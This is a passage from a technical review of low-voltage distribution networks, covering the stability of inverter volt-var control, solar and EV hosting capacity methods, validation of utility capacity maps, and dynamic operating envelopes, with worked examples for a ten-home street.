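In use, however, the software clips each inverter's reactive power to its limits, and Yuan and colleagues note that their theoretical analysis omits this step. Clipping is harmless when each inverter uses only its own voltage, but when inverters share readings it can break the collective condition, because an inverter at its limit can no longer compensate for another. The guarantee is also only local for the full power-flow equations, meaning that it holds if the voltages start close enough to the steady state. The paper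 leaves open how close they must be.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee safety. Yuan and colleagues leave voltage limits out of the training constraints because the available reactive power can't satisfy them under some loads. With their rules, the voltage can therefore settle outside the permitted band.

*NEO-Grid* (2025) is more cautious and learns only the parameters of a standard-shaped curve for each inverter. It replaces the power-flow equations with a neural network but takes its stability constraints from the linear model. The paper notes that an explicit criterion for the nonlinear system would be very hard to obtain. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) bounds the nonlinear part of every neuron and enforces a stability condition during training. However, it controls the frequency of a small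 grid, so its result doesn't apply directly to feeder voltages.

### Which results hold on a real street?

| Result | Update | Network model | Condition | Deadband and reactive power limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Immediate, all at once | Balanced, linear, X known | Largest singular value of AX below 1 | Both covered |
| Zhou and colleagues | Filtered, all at once | Balanced, linear, X known | γ below 2/(1 + largest eigenvalue of AX) | Both covered |
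| Russell and colleagues | Immediate, one-second steps | Single-phase, linear around an average day | Spectral radius below 1 (exact) | Neither covered |
| Yuan and colleagues | Filtered, all at once | Balanced, linear, X known | Collective condition and a small step size | Limits not covered for rules that share readings |

All four results cover only reactive power. Volt-watt control is steeper and acts through the resistance, which makes up most of the impedance of street cables. In the earlier street with ten homes on one phase, 50 kW of export raised the voltage to 254.8 V. Under the Australia A curve, the inverters then cut their export to 39.7 kW. The voltage falls to 252.8 V, below the 253 V threshold, so they return to 50 kW and the cycle repeats. The loop gain is about 1.1 with only ten inverters.

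In this case a little filtering is enough to stabilise the inverters. If they move halfway to the output specified by the curve at each step, they quickly settle at about 45 kW. But the voltage is then 253.9 V, still above the legal limit of 253 V, because the curve only starts reducing output at that limit. Staying within the limit would require cutting output to 40.5 kW.

When both curves are active, the matrix that determines the loop gain is XA_q + RA_p, where R is the resistance counterpart of X, and A_q and A_p hold the volt-var and volt-watt slopes. The proof for gains below one still works because R has no negative entries either, but it must also count any active power that an inverter gives up to make room for reactive power. The proof for filtered updates needs real eigenvalues, which are guaranteed only if all the inverters have the same ratio between their two slopes. Those ratios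 differ when some homes are above 253 V and others are below it. *Online Feedback Droop Scheduling in Distribution Grids* (2022) gives conditions for both curves together and finds that the two slopes tightly constrain each other. *Lyapunov Stability of Smart Inverters Using Linearized DistFlow Approximation* (2020) gives another condition for both curves, which includes the inverters' filter times. Both papers give sufficient conditions based on linear network models.

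The proofs rely on X being symmetric and having no negative entries. When the phases are unbalanced, X is no longer symmetric, and coupling between phases makes some entries negative. The argument for gains below one still holds if every entry is replaced by its absolute value, but the condition becomes stricter. For filtered updates, *Incremental Volt/Var Control for Distribution Networks via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2024) derives a three-phase condition and checks that X is positive definite on a 123-node test feeder. Each company would have to repeat that check on its own feeders. *Two-Layer Volt/VAR Control in Unbalanced Active Distribution Systems* (2019) derives a step-size limit that prevents inverters from endlessly correcting for each other (hunting).

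The theory can accommodate a mixture of manufacturers, because A can hold a different slope for every inverter. Identical settings may be riskier. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) argues that a uniform slope makes a feeder prone to instability, since a slope that is safe near the substation may be too steep at the far end. A proof does need an upper limit on each slope, and companies often lack the data to establish one. *Curtailment and Network Voltage Analysis Study (CANVAS)*, an Australian study of monitored homes, explains that an inverter's expected response depends on which version of the standard applied when it was installed. Its data on one fleet of home batteries included neither the settings nor the version. The standard has since changed again, in August 2024, according to Energy Networks Australia's *Changes to Inverter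 Standards*.

### Evidence from laboratories and homes

The evidence for oscillation comes mainly from simulation. In the 2024 study, every node of the 123-node feeder had a three-phase inverter of 60 to 200 kVA, and the immediate volt-var rule oscillated. This shows that oscillation can occur on an unbalanced network, but the simulation had so much inverter capacity and no filtering that it doesn't show ordinary feeders are close to oscillating. Laboratory tests have mostly covered individual devices rather than groups. EPRI's *IEEE 1547-2018 Open Source Distributed Energy Resource (OpenDER) Model* (2024) compares its volt-var model with two real inverters, a single-phase battery unit and a three-phase solar unit. Such a test can confirm that an inverter follows its curve, but it can't show how forty of them would behave on one line. There seem to be no published field measurements of a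 street's voltage oscillating for this reason. That is consistent with the low reactance of street cables and the filtering in most devices, but it may also be because few inverters were following the curves at all.

The field evidence on lost energy is better. Among the solar homes in CANVAS, volt-var control reduced generation by an average of 0.08% and at most about 4.5%, and the median home lost nothing. For a system that generates 7,000 kWh a year, the average loss is about 6 kWh and the largest about 315 kWh. Few of the inverters visibly followed a volt-var curve, but the average loss was still only about 0.09% when the researchers modelled every system with the 2020 curve. These figures exclude losses from volt-watt control.

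Volt-watt losses should also have been rare on most Queensland streets at the time. *Integrating Growing PV Installations on the Queenslands Distribution Network* (2022) reports readings from 3,864 monitors on Energex's low-voltage network, many of them at the ends of lines, for the peak week of February 2021. At 98.6% of the monitors, the voltage was at or below 253 V at least 99% of the time. More solar has connected since, and Geth said in 2026 that voltage problems remain significant even with both curves in force, partly because many inverters have the wrong settings.

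Before the 2020 standard appeared, experts disagreed about how much energy households should give up. In a submission on the draft, UNSW (2020), a university in Sydney, argued that both curves should act only near the upper voltage limit until there was good evidence for acting earlier. The adopted curve for Australia A starts to absorb reactive power at 240 V, well below that limit. Wilmont (2020), in *WA DER experiences*, set out targets for Western Australia that volt-watt control should affect a system less than 1% of the time and volt-var control should reduce its energy output by less than 5%. Even the worst-affected home in CANVAS was within the volt-var target. Losses are uneven because the curves respond to local voltage. A home at the end of a long line can lose energy every sunny day while an identical system beside the transformer loses none.

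## How much solar or how many electric vehicles can a feeder take?

A feeder's hosting capacity is how much solar, or how many electric vehicles or other devices, it can take before it breaks a stated limit. Network companies use the figure to decide whom to connect and where to lay thicker cable. The same feeder can have different hosting capacities, depending on which limit the planner uses, which devices people add, where they connect them, and how much risk of a violation the planner accepts.

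Hashmi (2025), in *DER Hosting capacity for distribution networks*, finds no universally accepted definition of hosting capacity and proposes six, from technical to economic and regulatory. He also records two rules of thumb for solar. One allows up to 15% of a feeder's peak demand, and the other allows up to 100% of its minimum demand. The two rules can give very different limits for the same feeder. Bhusal, Sadikovic and Ben-Idris (2021), in *Hosting Capacity Approach Implications*, describe one feeder with a peak of 11.3 MW and a minimum of 5.6 MW, and a neighbouring one with a peak of 9.4 MW and a minimum of 1.2 MW. On the first, the 15% rule would allow 1.7 MW of solar and the minimum-demand rule 5.6 MW. On the second, they would allow 1.4 MW and 1.2 MW respectively.

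### Drawing streets at random

A planner rarely knows which homes will buy solar. The probabilistic, or Monte Carlo, method tries many possibilities:

1. Choose a level of penetration, such as 3 kW of solar on half the homes.
2. Draw at random which homes have it, the size of each system, any phases that the records lack, and a profile of load and weather.
3. Run a power flow and record any voltage or current outside its limit.
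4. Repeat, often 1,000 times, and calculate the share of draws with a violation.
5. Raise the penetration and start again, until that share reaches the permitted risk, such as 5%.

Deakin, Crozier and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Hosting Capacity in LV Distribution Networks*, define the capacity Φ at risk ε by

**Pr(highest voltage at any home > limit, given Φ) = ε.**

They also found a faster method, which calculates the system size at which the first home reaches the limit in each draw, then takes the size that only 5% of draws fall below. On a feeder with 175 homes, this cut the computing time from 103 seconds to 6 and changed the answer by less than 1%.

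The earlier street with ten homes at the end of a cable is small enough to solve without sampling. Each conductor has a resistance of 0.025 ohms, the transformer is at 245 V and the limit is 253 V. Suppose nobody knows the phases, and each home is equally likely to be on any of the three. If n homes share the busiest phase and every home exports I amps, the phase wire carries nI. The neutral adds the effect of another nI, less half of what the other homes export. The voltage on that phase therefore rises by 0.025 × I × (2.5n − 5). Counting all 59,049 ways to assign the phases gives:

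| Permitted share of assignments that fail | Most homes on one phase without a violation | Export per home | Street total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.0 kW | 40 kW |
| 5% | 7 | 6.5 kW | 65 kW |
| 10% | 6 | 8.1 kW | 81 kW |
| 25% | 5 | 10.8 kW | 108 kW |

These percentages describe uncertainty about the wiring. A real street has only one wiring assignment, so at 10.8 kW per home about 77% of such streets never break the limit and the other 23% can break it every clear noon. Brohi, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Hosting Capacity Assessment and Enhancement Techniques for Distributed Energy Resources*, distinguish this kind of uncertainty (epistemic) from the variability of weather and load (aleatory). Many studies sample both at once and report a single percentage, so readers can't tell whether a 5% risk means that one street in twenty has a problem or that every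 street occasionally does.

### Worst cases, time series and formulas

A worst-case study assumes full solar output and minimum demand, as in the top row of the table. It is quick, but Brohi and colleagues warn that it tends to underestimate capacity. A time-series study simulates a fixed arrangement of devices using months of measured load and weather. It shows how long violations last, but it needs detailed data and many power-flow calculations.

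*Efficient Quantile-Resolved Hosting Capacity Assessment on Nodal Level for Low-Voltage Grids* (Köhler, Mora and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that planning for realistic variety in load and generation can cut reinforcement costs by up to 45% compared with worst-case planning. The researchers study a real German network with 38 loads, using profiles from a year of quarter-hourly measurements. For each quarter-hour, they calculate how much load each location could add. A location's capacity at 5% risk is the load it could add 95% of the time.

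The full calculation took 38 hours, while a faster method that fits a normal distribution to the loads took 50 seconds. The faster method's mean capacities were within 3.5% of the full results, but it was less accurate at the low end of the range. At almost all locations, the error in the 5% figure stayed below 0.8 standard deviations. That bound is loose because, if capacity is roughly normally distributed, an error that large turns a nominal risk of 5% into about 20% or 0.7%, depending on the error's direction.

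Makhalfih, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resources Hosting Capacity Assessment*, tried three industry methods on a European test feeder with 55 homes. The iterative method enlarges one solar system at one location until it exceeds a limit on the feeder, and took 50 seconds. Its results can't be added together, because each is calculated as if nobody else installs anything. The stochastic method places many systems at random and took 15 seconds. The streamlined method uses a formula and took 0.035 seconds, but Makhalfih and colleagues rate its accuracy as low.

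For solar with no reactive power, the streamlined formula multiplies the voltage headroom by the nominal voltage and divides by the resistance. With all ten homes of the example street on one phase, it gives 8 × 230 / 0.05, or 36.8 kW. The true limit is 40.5 kW, so the formula errs on the safe side here, because it uses 230 V instead of the actual 253 V.

### What changes the answer most

Published results are hard to compare because studies use different feeders and assumptions (*Hosting capacity of photovoltaic systems in low voltage distribution systems*, 2022). Each row of the table therefore shows a change within a single study or example. Rows that cite no study are calculations with illustrative values.

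| Assumption changed | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Substation voltage, from 1.05 to 1.00 per unit | Deakin and colleagues: 55 homes, half with solar, 5% risk | 15.3 kW becomes 92.4 kW |
| Homes with solar, from all to a quarter | Deakin and colleagues: two feeders | Each system can be 50–100% larger |
| Phases, from all ten homes on one to a 4-3-3 split | Ten-home street | 40 kW becomes 162 kW |
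| Location, from the far end to evenly along the cable | Uniform cable, linear equation | Capacity doubles |
| Inverters, from no reactive power to the Australia A curve at 253 V | Linear equation, reactance a third of resistance | About 16% more |
| Vehicles charging at the peak, from 20% to 80% | Room for 14 chargers, 5% risk of overload | About 48 vehicles becomes 15 |
| Loads, from measured to normally distributed | Köhler and colleagues: 10-node test network | 5% figure moves by about 0.1–0.5 standard deviations |

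Substation voltage had by far the largest effect in Deakin and colleagues' study. The sixfold difference implies that the higher setting left only about 0.01 per unit of headroom. Under the 1.10 limit that Britain and Australia use, the same change would roughly double the capacity. Many studies nevertheless fix this voltage. *Risk-Aware Hosting Capacity Analysis for Flexible Load Interconnection in Distribution Networks* (2026), for example, sets it at 1.0 per unit and models a 123-node feeder as a single phase, so its risk figures omit the two largest effects in the table.

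The permitted size of each solar system can be lower when most homes have one than when all do. On a feeder with 24 homes, Deakin and colleagues found that the permitted size at 5% risk was lowest when about 80% of homes had solar. They presume this is because the phases can be more unequal when some homes have none.

The vehicle row assumes that drivers decide independently when to charge, each with the same probability. A cheap overnight tariff could raise that probability for everyone at once. *Impact of Work Schedule Flexibility on EV Hosting Capacity* (2026), which uses data from an Arizona feeder, assumes 7.2 kW chargers and one-way commutes of 27 to 37 miles. Its cautious version uses the most extreme value in each assumed range, but it does not cover values outside those ranges.

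Coarse time steps can make the calculated capacity too high, because averaging hides short peaks. If the ten homes are all on one phase and export 50 kW for ten minutes and 20 kW for five, their quarter-hour average is 40 kW, which is within the limit even though the 50 kW peak exceeds it.

The criterion used to calculate a feeder's capacity can affect the result as much as the physics does. Californian utilities added a rule that power must never flow backwards through the remote-controlled switches that can move customers to a neighbouring feeder. Bhusal and colleagues compared this rule with simulations of the actual transfers on their two feeders and found that it overestimated capacity on some sections and underestimated it on others. They write at one point that the rule overestimates capacity but conclude that it is "prohibitively conservative", so it is unclear whether the rule gives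 too much or too little capacity overall. Some switching arrangements left two-thirds of the sections with no capacity for new load.

### Sampling error and model error

Suppose 1,000 independent draws produce no violation. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%. The sample specification earlier allowed 0.1% per day. Showing that a system meets this limit with the same confidence requires 2,995 draws without a violation, each covering a whole day. A year of quarter-hourly readings has about 35,000 values but only 365 days, so even if the days were independent and all free of violations, the bound would be 0.8%.

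All these bounds assume that the draws come from the right distributions. More draws reduce sampling error but not an error that every draw shares. In Deakin and colleagues' study, two runs of 1,000 draws differed by less than 3% on each feeder, far less than the sixfold effect of the substation voltage. If a model splits the street's ten homes 4-3-3 across the phases, a million draws at 6 kW per home will show no violation, even if all ten homes are on one phase and break the limit at noon on every clear day. *Importance of Aggregated DER Installed Capacity in Distribution Networks* (2026) warns that wrong figures for installed devices also push capacity estimates systematically up or down.

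In *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization*, Abubakar, Assabil and colleagues (2026) tested a solar plant on a simulated 34-node feeder in 500 new scenarios, and 491 were safe. An exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 96.9% of such scenarios are safe, above the required 90%.

The same level of solar, about 71% of demand, removed existing low-voltage violations on two of three other feeders. On the third, the voltage reached about 1.081 per unit, above the limit of 1.05. The certificate also has gaps on the original feeder. Its definition of a safe scenario omits line currents, and the scenarios sample demand independently of the weather, so they can't reproduce a heatwave that raises both solar output and air-conditioning load.

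Abubakar and colleagues trained two neural networks to imitate the simulator so that they could search for good designs faster. The networks had almost the same average error on test data, but on the designs that the search produced, one matched the simulator 44% of the time and the other 93%. The search concentrates on designs close to the limits, where a small error changes whether a design is classed as safe. In this case, the network with the 44% match erred by rejecting safe designs.

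### Do published capacity maps match the network?

Atlas Public Policy's *Hosting Capacity Maps for EV Charging* (2024) reports that 58 of about 3,000 American utilities, spread across 26 states, publish some form of capacity map. Companies that build vehicle chargers told Atlas that the maps save time by helping them avoid full feeders.

California's first system-wide maps, published in January 2019, were badly wrong. The map from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) showed little or no room for new solar on about 80% of its feeders, although customers were still connecting systems. Results from all three large utilities showed little or no room for new load on 60–70% of their networks. The Interstate Renewable Energy Council (IREC), a non-profit that promotes clean energy, questioned both sets of results and describes the dispute in *Validation is critical to making hosting capacity analysis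 a clean energy game changer* (2020).

PG&E checked its solar results and conceded that they were wrong. It had published nothing for about a third of its circuits, because the models produced errors instead of a power-flow solution. It hired a consultant to automate the checks, and Nagarajan and Zakai (2022), in *Data Validation for Hosting Capacity Analyses*, put the repair time at about 15 months. The three utilities at first resisted investigating their load results, then agreed. Because these results were so alike, IREC suspected the method more than the data. NV Energy in Nevada, which used the same method, found a fault that made the software report zero capacity for every feeder on a substation transformer if the voltage on any one line section was below 116 V. Nagarajan and Zakai report that more than two years after the Californian load results were published, nobody had validated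 them.

Comparisons with detailed connection studies are rarer. Nagarajan and Zakai mention a feeder with a published capacity of zero that turned out to have room for several megawatts once the utility had processed an application. They give no error rate. Their report isn't independent of IREC, since IREC supported the work and Zakai is its attorney.

All of these errors understated capacity, which developers notice and complain about. Overstated capacity is more dangerous and harder to spot. IREC found that most utilities review every result of zero. For results that are too high, it could recommend only random checks. No utility claimed to have validated its data comprehensively. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025) describes a more careful process, in which software flags errors and an expert at the network company corrects them before the capacity study begins.

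Maps also go out of date. Xcel Energy updated its Minnesota map only once a year, according to CleanTechnica's *Hosting Capacity Analysis Could Simplify Grid Interconnection For Distributed Energy Resources* (2021). IREC's *The evolution of hosting capacity analysis as a grid modernization tool* reports that EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, argues that capacity results can inform the review of a connection request but shouldn't automate it, while California has moved to build them into its connection process.

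There seems to be no comparable published check of an Australian map. Makhalfih and colleagues, one of whom works for the Australian network company Essential Energy, compared methods with each other on a European test feeder, so their accuracy ratings are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on real Australian streets. The Energex monitor readings described earlier show how often voltages exceeded 253 V, but they don't test a capacity forecast.

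### Using a planning estimate in a safety specification

A controller's designer can use a planning study to find which streets are close to their limits and which limit they would reach first. The draws that fail make good test cases. If the network company enforces a cap on the size of each solar system, the designer can assume that cap in a proof, which narrows the set H of household behaviour that the proof has to cover.

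The permitted risk doesn't carry over to the sample specification, because a 5% share of failing draws is fifty times that specification's δ of 0.001 and may refer to streets or hours instead of days. Recalculating the capacity more often removes some of the uncertainty. Köhler and colleagues' method takes 50 seconds, which is fast enough to run every quarter-hour, but few network companies receive household readings that quickly.

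A cap that looks safe in planning can also fail in operation, because software can create combinations of load that the study did not cover. In the table for the ten-home street, 4 kW per home was safe for every assignment of phases. Suppose six homes on phase a export 4 kW each. The other four, on phase c, have no solar, and an aggregator tells them to use cheap midday power. Each charges a car at 32 amps and a 10 kW battery at about 43 amps. Their combined 300 amps return through the shared neutral and raise the voltage on phase a to about 253.6 V. The planning study did not include this case because it assumed that homes consume nothing at noon, which is the worst case on a single phase but not on three.

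## Can limits set for each household keep the whole feeder safe?

A fixed export limit has to be safe in the worst hour of the year, so it is stricter than necessary in most other hours. With dynamic operating envelopes, the network company recalculates each home's import and export limits every few minutes. The household or its aggregator can run its devices as it likes within those limits.

Envelopes divide a safety proof into two parts. The software that runs a home battery has to keep one home within its limits, which it can check at a single meter. The network company has to prove that the wires are safe whenever every home stays within its limits, which is much harder because the proof has to cover every combination of permitted use.

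### From forecast to inverter

Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam (2026), in *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, a report for Australia's science agency CSIRO, describe how the Australian schemes work:

1. **Registration.** An installer tests the inverter and links it to the network company's server over an encrypted connection. The link follows CSIP-AUS, the Australian version of an international communication standard.
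2. **Forecast.** The company estimates load and solar output for the next interval from weather data and whatever measurements it has.
3. **Network calculation.** It works out how much more power the transformer and cables can carry.
4. **Allocation.** It divides this capacity among the homes.
5. **Message.** The server sends each home its limits and the period for which they are valid, and the device acknowledges them.
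6. **Response.** The inverter adjusts its output to keep the home within the limits.
7. **Check.** The inverter reports the actual export, which the company compares with the limit.
8. **Default.** If no new limit arrives within a set time, the inverter falls back to a low fixed limit, such as 1.5 kW per phase.

Energex repeats the calculation every 5 minutes, and SA Power Networks, which runs South Australia's distribution network, repeats it every 15 minutes. In *A Review of Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, Wickramasinghe, Vilathgamuwa and colleagues (2025) favour 5 minutes because the Australian electricity market sets its schedules at the same interval.

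Errors in the forecast cause errors in the limits. Suppose the company expects 245 V at the transformer on the earlier street with ten homes on one phase. It can then allow 40.5 kW of export in total, which brings the homes to exactly 253 V. If the transformer is really at 246 V, the same export brings them to 254 V, even though every home has kept to its limit. More frequent updates help only if the forecast improves each time. AEMO's *Determining the impact of update frequency on operating envelope efficacy* reports very little difference between the day-ahead forecasts and those made during the day in Project EDGE, an Australian field trial.

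### The calculation and its hidden assumption

Let pᵢ be the extra power that home i may import. The usual calculation is to

**maximise Σ pᵢ**

subject to four conditions:

- the power-flow equations hold;
- the voltage at every home stays between V_min and V_max;
- on each phase of the transformer, P² + Q² ≤ S², where S is its rating;
- each pᵢ lies between zero and what the home's devices can draw.

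The export calculation is the same with the sign of pᵢ reversed. The solution p\* gives each home its limit, and it shows that the network is safe if every home uses its limit in full. But households are free to use less, so a guarantee needs a stronger statement:

**the network is safe for every u with 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ pᵢ\*.**

De Carvalho and colleagues explain that the usual method assumes this statement is true. Coupling between phases can make it false, because exports that hold down the voltage on another phase may stop, and that voltage then rises.

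Suppose the ten homes are split four, three and three across phases a, b and c, and the transformer is at 248 V on a sunny day. All ten homes can export 10.1 kW each before the voltage on phase a reaches 253 V. The usual calculation therefore allows 10.1 kW per home, or 101 kW for the street. Now suppose the six homes on phases b and c stop exporting, perhaps to charge their own batteries. Their current no longer offsets phase a's current in the neutral, so the voltage on phase a rises to about 256 V, even though every home is within its limit.

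The limit has to fall to 6.3 kW per home, or 63 kW in total, to be safe in this case too. This cuts the street's apparent capacity by more than a third.

Some business models make such partial use likely. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) describes a trial in which retailers paid customers for permission to reduce their solar output when wholesale prices were negative. If one retailer's customers in a street were mostly on phases b and c, the retailer's command would create the case above. The trial developed ways for the retailers' systems to work alongside the network company's envelopes. But a retailer that only reduces export can't exceed an export limit, so checking individual limits wouldn't detect the problem.

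### What robust limits cost

De Carvalho and colleagues calculate limits that should also hold for partial use, and compare them with the usual limits on two feeders. The first is a 4.16 kV feeder with only two nodes, and its phase c voltage is already near the lower limit. The second is a model of a Belgian low-voltage feeder with 15 homes, each with solar panels, a battery and a car charger that can also discharge the car.

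| Feeder and method (full equations) | Total import allowed | Total export allowed | Lowest voltage when one phase's homes or devices are idle | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, usual | 755 kW | 1,307 kW | 0.924 per unit | 0.95 |
| Two nodes, robust | 455 kW | 599 kW | 0.950 per unit | 0.95 |
| Belgian, usual | 54.0 kW | 111.2 kW | 0.858 per unit | 0.90 |
| Belgian, robust | 31.1 kW | 56.2 kW | 0.919 per unit | 0.90 |

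On the two-node feeder, the usual method gives phase c a larger import limit than phase b, although phase c is much closer to its voltage limit. The larger limit depends on load on phase b to hold up the voltage on phase c. When phase b is idle, the voltage on phase c falls to 0.924 per unit. Partial use can also cause violations. When every home on the Belgian feeder used a random share of the limit set by the usual method, the voltage fell to 0.880 per unit, with 12 violations.

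With the linear three-phase equations, the robust problem has a neat solution. Let the matrix R give the fall in squared voltage at each point for each unit of import at each home. Some of its entries are positive and some are negative, so split it into a positive part R⁺ and a negative part R⁻. The voltage limits become

**R⁺p ≤ the largest further fall allowed, and R⁻p ≥ the smallest (a negative number if the voltage may rise).**

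For each voltage, the first inequality is for the case where every load that lowers the voltage runs at full power and every load that raises it draws nothing. The second is for the reverse case. Together they cover every permitted pattern of import. The problem is as quick to solve as the usual linear one, taking about 0.02 seconds for the Belgian feeder.

However, the guarantee applies only to the linear equations. On the two-node feeder, this method allows 703 kW of import, but under the full equations the voltage on phase c falls to 0.944 per unit when phase b is idle, which is below the limit. On the Belgian feeder it allows 42.6 kW, and the voltage falls to 0.896 per unit when the homes on phase c are idle. These violations are milder than those of the usual method, but a proof of safety has to rule out small violations too.

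The robust rows in the table come from the full equations, which have no simple formula for the worst case. De Carvalho and colleagues therefore solve the problem once for each of the seven combinations of active phases and keep the lowest limits, which takes under two seconds. They call this a heuristic. If each of fifteen homes is either idle or at full power, there are 32,768 combinations, and the seven runs cover only those in which all the homes on a phase do the same thing. In the published tests on the Belgian feeder, the voltage never fell below 0.914 per unit, so the method may also be stricter than necessary.

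Import and export limits are calculated separately, which leaves another gap. On the street with 6.3 kW export limits, phase a reaches about 255 V if its four homes export fully while the other six each draw 7 kW to charge a car. The export limits were safe for every pattern of export, and the import limits might be safe for every pattern of import, but neither calculation covers some homes exporting while others import. This will become more common as batteries spread, because one household may be selling power while its neighbour is buying.

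### Checking the corners

Fang and colleagues cover import and export together. Each battery's envelope ranges from a charging limit to a discharging limit. The ranges of two batteries form a rectangle, and those of n batteries form an n-dimensional box with 2ⁿ corners. At each corner, every battery is at one end of its range.

Any point in the box is a weighted average of the corners. The set that the semidefinite relaxation allows is convex, so if it contains the corners, it contains the whole box. The method therefore needs to check only the corners, and the rank-one conditions apply only to them.

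The number of corners doubles with each added battery, from 4 for two batteries to 32,768 for 15 and about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 66. The method also checks each corner against 1,000 samples of household demand, so it can't handle a whole street in its current form. Fang and colleagues leave methods for more locations to future work.

The rank-one conditions also become harder to meet as the group grows. The proof requires the quantity

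**λ · 2ⁿ / [(1 − α)β]**

to be small enough, where β is the penalty on losses, α is the required reliability and λ is the penalty on exceeding the permitted risk. In the published test it is 0.4. Keeping it there for ten batteries instead of two would take a loss penalty 256 times as large. Since wide envelopes allow large flows and large losses, such a penalty would push the optimiser towards narrow ones. The solutions may turn out to be rank-one without it, as often happens in practice, but then the theorem no longer guarantees it.

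The reliability α was 90%. The optimiser requires the average margin of the worst tenth of the demand samples to be at least zero, which ensures that at least 90% of the samples are safe. This guarantee covers only the samples used in the calculation, not future days. The model also lets demand at each load point shift by up to 5% of its forecast to help keep the network safe, but real households do not adjust their demand this way unless someone controls their devices.

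The test on the 13-node feeder simulated two 1 kW batteries for 24 hours. Without envelopes, the batteries earned 23.0 US cents a day from price differences, and the violation rate was 9.49%. Envelopes reduced earnings to 21.8 cents, or 94.6% as much, with no violations in 5,000 new demand samples for each hour. Volt-var control without envelopes kept 98.6% of the profit and cut the violation rate to 0.09%, so in this case most of the reduction in violations was possible without any central calculation.

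Finding no violations in 5,000 independent samples an hour gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.06% on the chance of a violation during the day. That would meet the sample specification's limit of 0.1% if real demand followed the simulated distribution. But the batteries followed a single schedule in the test, so the result provides little evidence about the other schedules that the envelopes would have allowed.

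### Who gets the capacity?

Many different sets of limits are safe for the same feeder. Choosing the set with the highest total favours homes near the transformer, because their export raises the voltage least. Nimalsiri and colleagues compare five rules for choosing the limits in a simulation of an Australian feeder with 123 single-phase customers, 90 of whom have solar and a 5 kVA inverter. The study covers only export.

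| Rule | What the optimiser does | Total solar export | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Gives every home the same limit | 99 kW | 0.34 |
| Competitive | Maximises the total | 260 kW | 0.52 |
| Log-fairness | Maximises the sum of the logarithms of the limits | 248 kW | 0.75 |
| Tracking | Minimises the squared gaps between requests and limits | 285 kW | 0.82 |
| Weighted tracking | Does the same, with a weight for each home | 272 kW | 0.93 |

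Under the equal rule, each home can export only about 1.07 kW, because the worst-placed home determines the limit for everyone. The competitive rule gives one home at the end of the feeder a limit of zero, but more than doubles the total allowed export. The log-fairness rule never gives a home a limit of zero, because the logarithm of a limit falls without bound as the limit approaches zero.

Nimalsiri and colleagues call the last two rules prosumer-led. A prosumer is a customer who both uses and produces electricity. Each home first tells the network company how much it would like to export. The weights then favour homes that have a high impedance to the transformer and homes that received a small share of their past requests. A correction to the impedance weighting keeps homes near the transformer from losing too much. Under weighted tracking, the home at the end of the feeder asked for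 3.65 kW and got 1.78 kW, while a home near the transformer asked for 4.5 kW and got 3.53 kW. The competitive rule would have given the home near the transformer 5 kW.

The competitive rule is designed only to maximise the total, so it should have the highest one, yet tracking's total is 25 kW higher. This is probably because the competitive rule gave some homes more than they could use. One home halfway along the feeder requested 3.9 kW and received a limit of 4.9 kW, and the extra 1 kW took up capacity that could have gone to a neighbour.

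The fairness scores also need care. They use Jain's index,

**J = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²),**

where xᵢ is a home's limit divided by its request. J is 1 when every home gets the same share of what it asked for. This definition favours rules that take requests into account, and a home that asks for almost nothing can distort it. If every home had asked for between 1.07 and 5 kW and received 1.07 kW, the index could not be below 0.58. The equal rule's score of 0.34 therefore probably reflects a few homes with tiny requests, whose limits were many times what they had asked for.

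Network companies mostly use the equal rule because it is simple and easy to defend. SA Power Networks uses a variant that starts with equal limits and then shares out any capacity that some homes leave unused. According to Geth, companies could make their limits fairer but struggle to justify their decisions. A customer who loses income to a neighbour may ask why, and it is hard to explain that the optimiser took the impedance of their connection into account. Nimalsiri and colleagues suggest paying homes that receive less than they would have under the equal rule.

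The choice of rule can also affect safety. As formulated, all five rules check the network only when every home is at its limit, so they assume it is also safe when some homes stay below their limits. Requests add a further risk, because a household may ask for more than it means to export. An exaggerated request wastes capacity on a single phase, and on three phases it can also lead the optimiser to set limits that are safe only if the requested export arrives. Nimalsiri and colleagues propose checking requests against device ratings and past meter readings, and perhaps penalising false ones.

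### Envelopes without a network model

All these calculations need a model of the low-voltage network, which most companies don't have. For *Assessing the Benefits of Using Operating Envelopes to Orchestrate DERs Across Australia* (2023), Ochoa, Givisiez and colleagues surveyed Australia's network companies and found that none could yet calculate envelopes from a full model with full monitoring. They also simulated this ideal method and three simpler ones on realistic unbalanced networks.

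| Method | What it needs | Where Ochoa and colleagues recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer capacity | The transformer's rating and load | Streets where few homes have envelopes |
| Capacity and critical voltage | The same, plus past power and voltage at the worst-placed home | Medium numbers |
| Capacity and voltage difference | The same, plus past voltage at the start of the feeder | Medium numbers |
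| Ideal | Full network model, all homes metered, transformer monitored | High numbers |

The transformer method divides the transformer's spare capacity among the homes and ignores voltage. If the transformer has 100 kW to spare, each of ten homes gets 10 kW, although ten homes on one phase of the example street could export only 4 kW each. Ochoa and colleagues expect volt-var and volt-watt control to deal with the excess voltage while few homes are involved.

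The two middle methods fit a curve to past readings that shows how the voltage at the worst-placed home changes with power. SA Power Networks similarly uses templates to give each transformer a limit on reverse power, based on the type of network below it. It then estimates load and solar output from live weather data to work out how much of that limit is left. Such rules can work well on average, but a curve reflects only how power was split across the phases in the past, so a few large new batteries on one phase could make it wrong.

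Neural networks can do the same with more inputs. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe one that learns to predict voltages from smart-meter data and can work when only 20% of customers have a meter, but it needs retraining for each electricity network. Another approach estimates the impedances from meter data and then uses ordinary circuit equations, but it needs a meter in every home and a correct record of each customer's phase.

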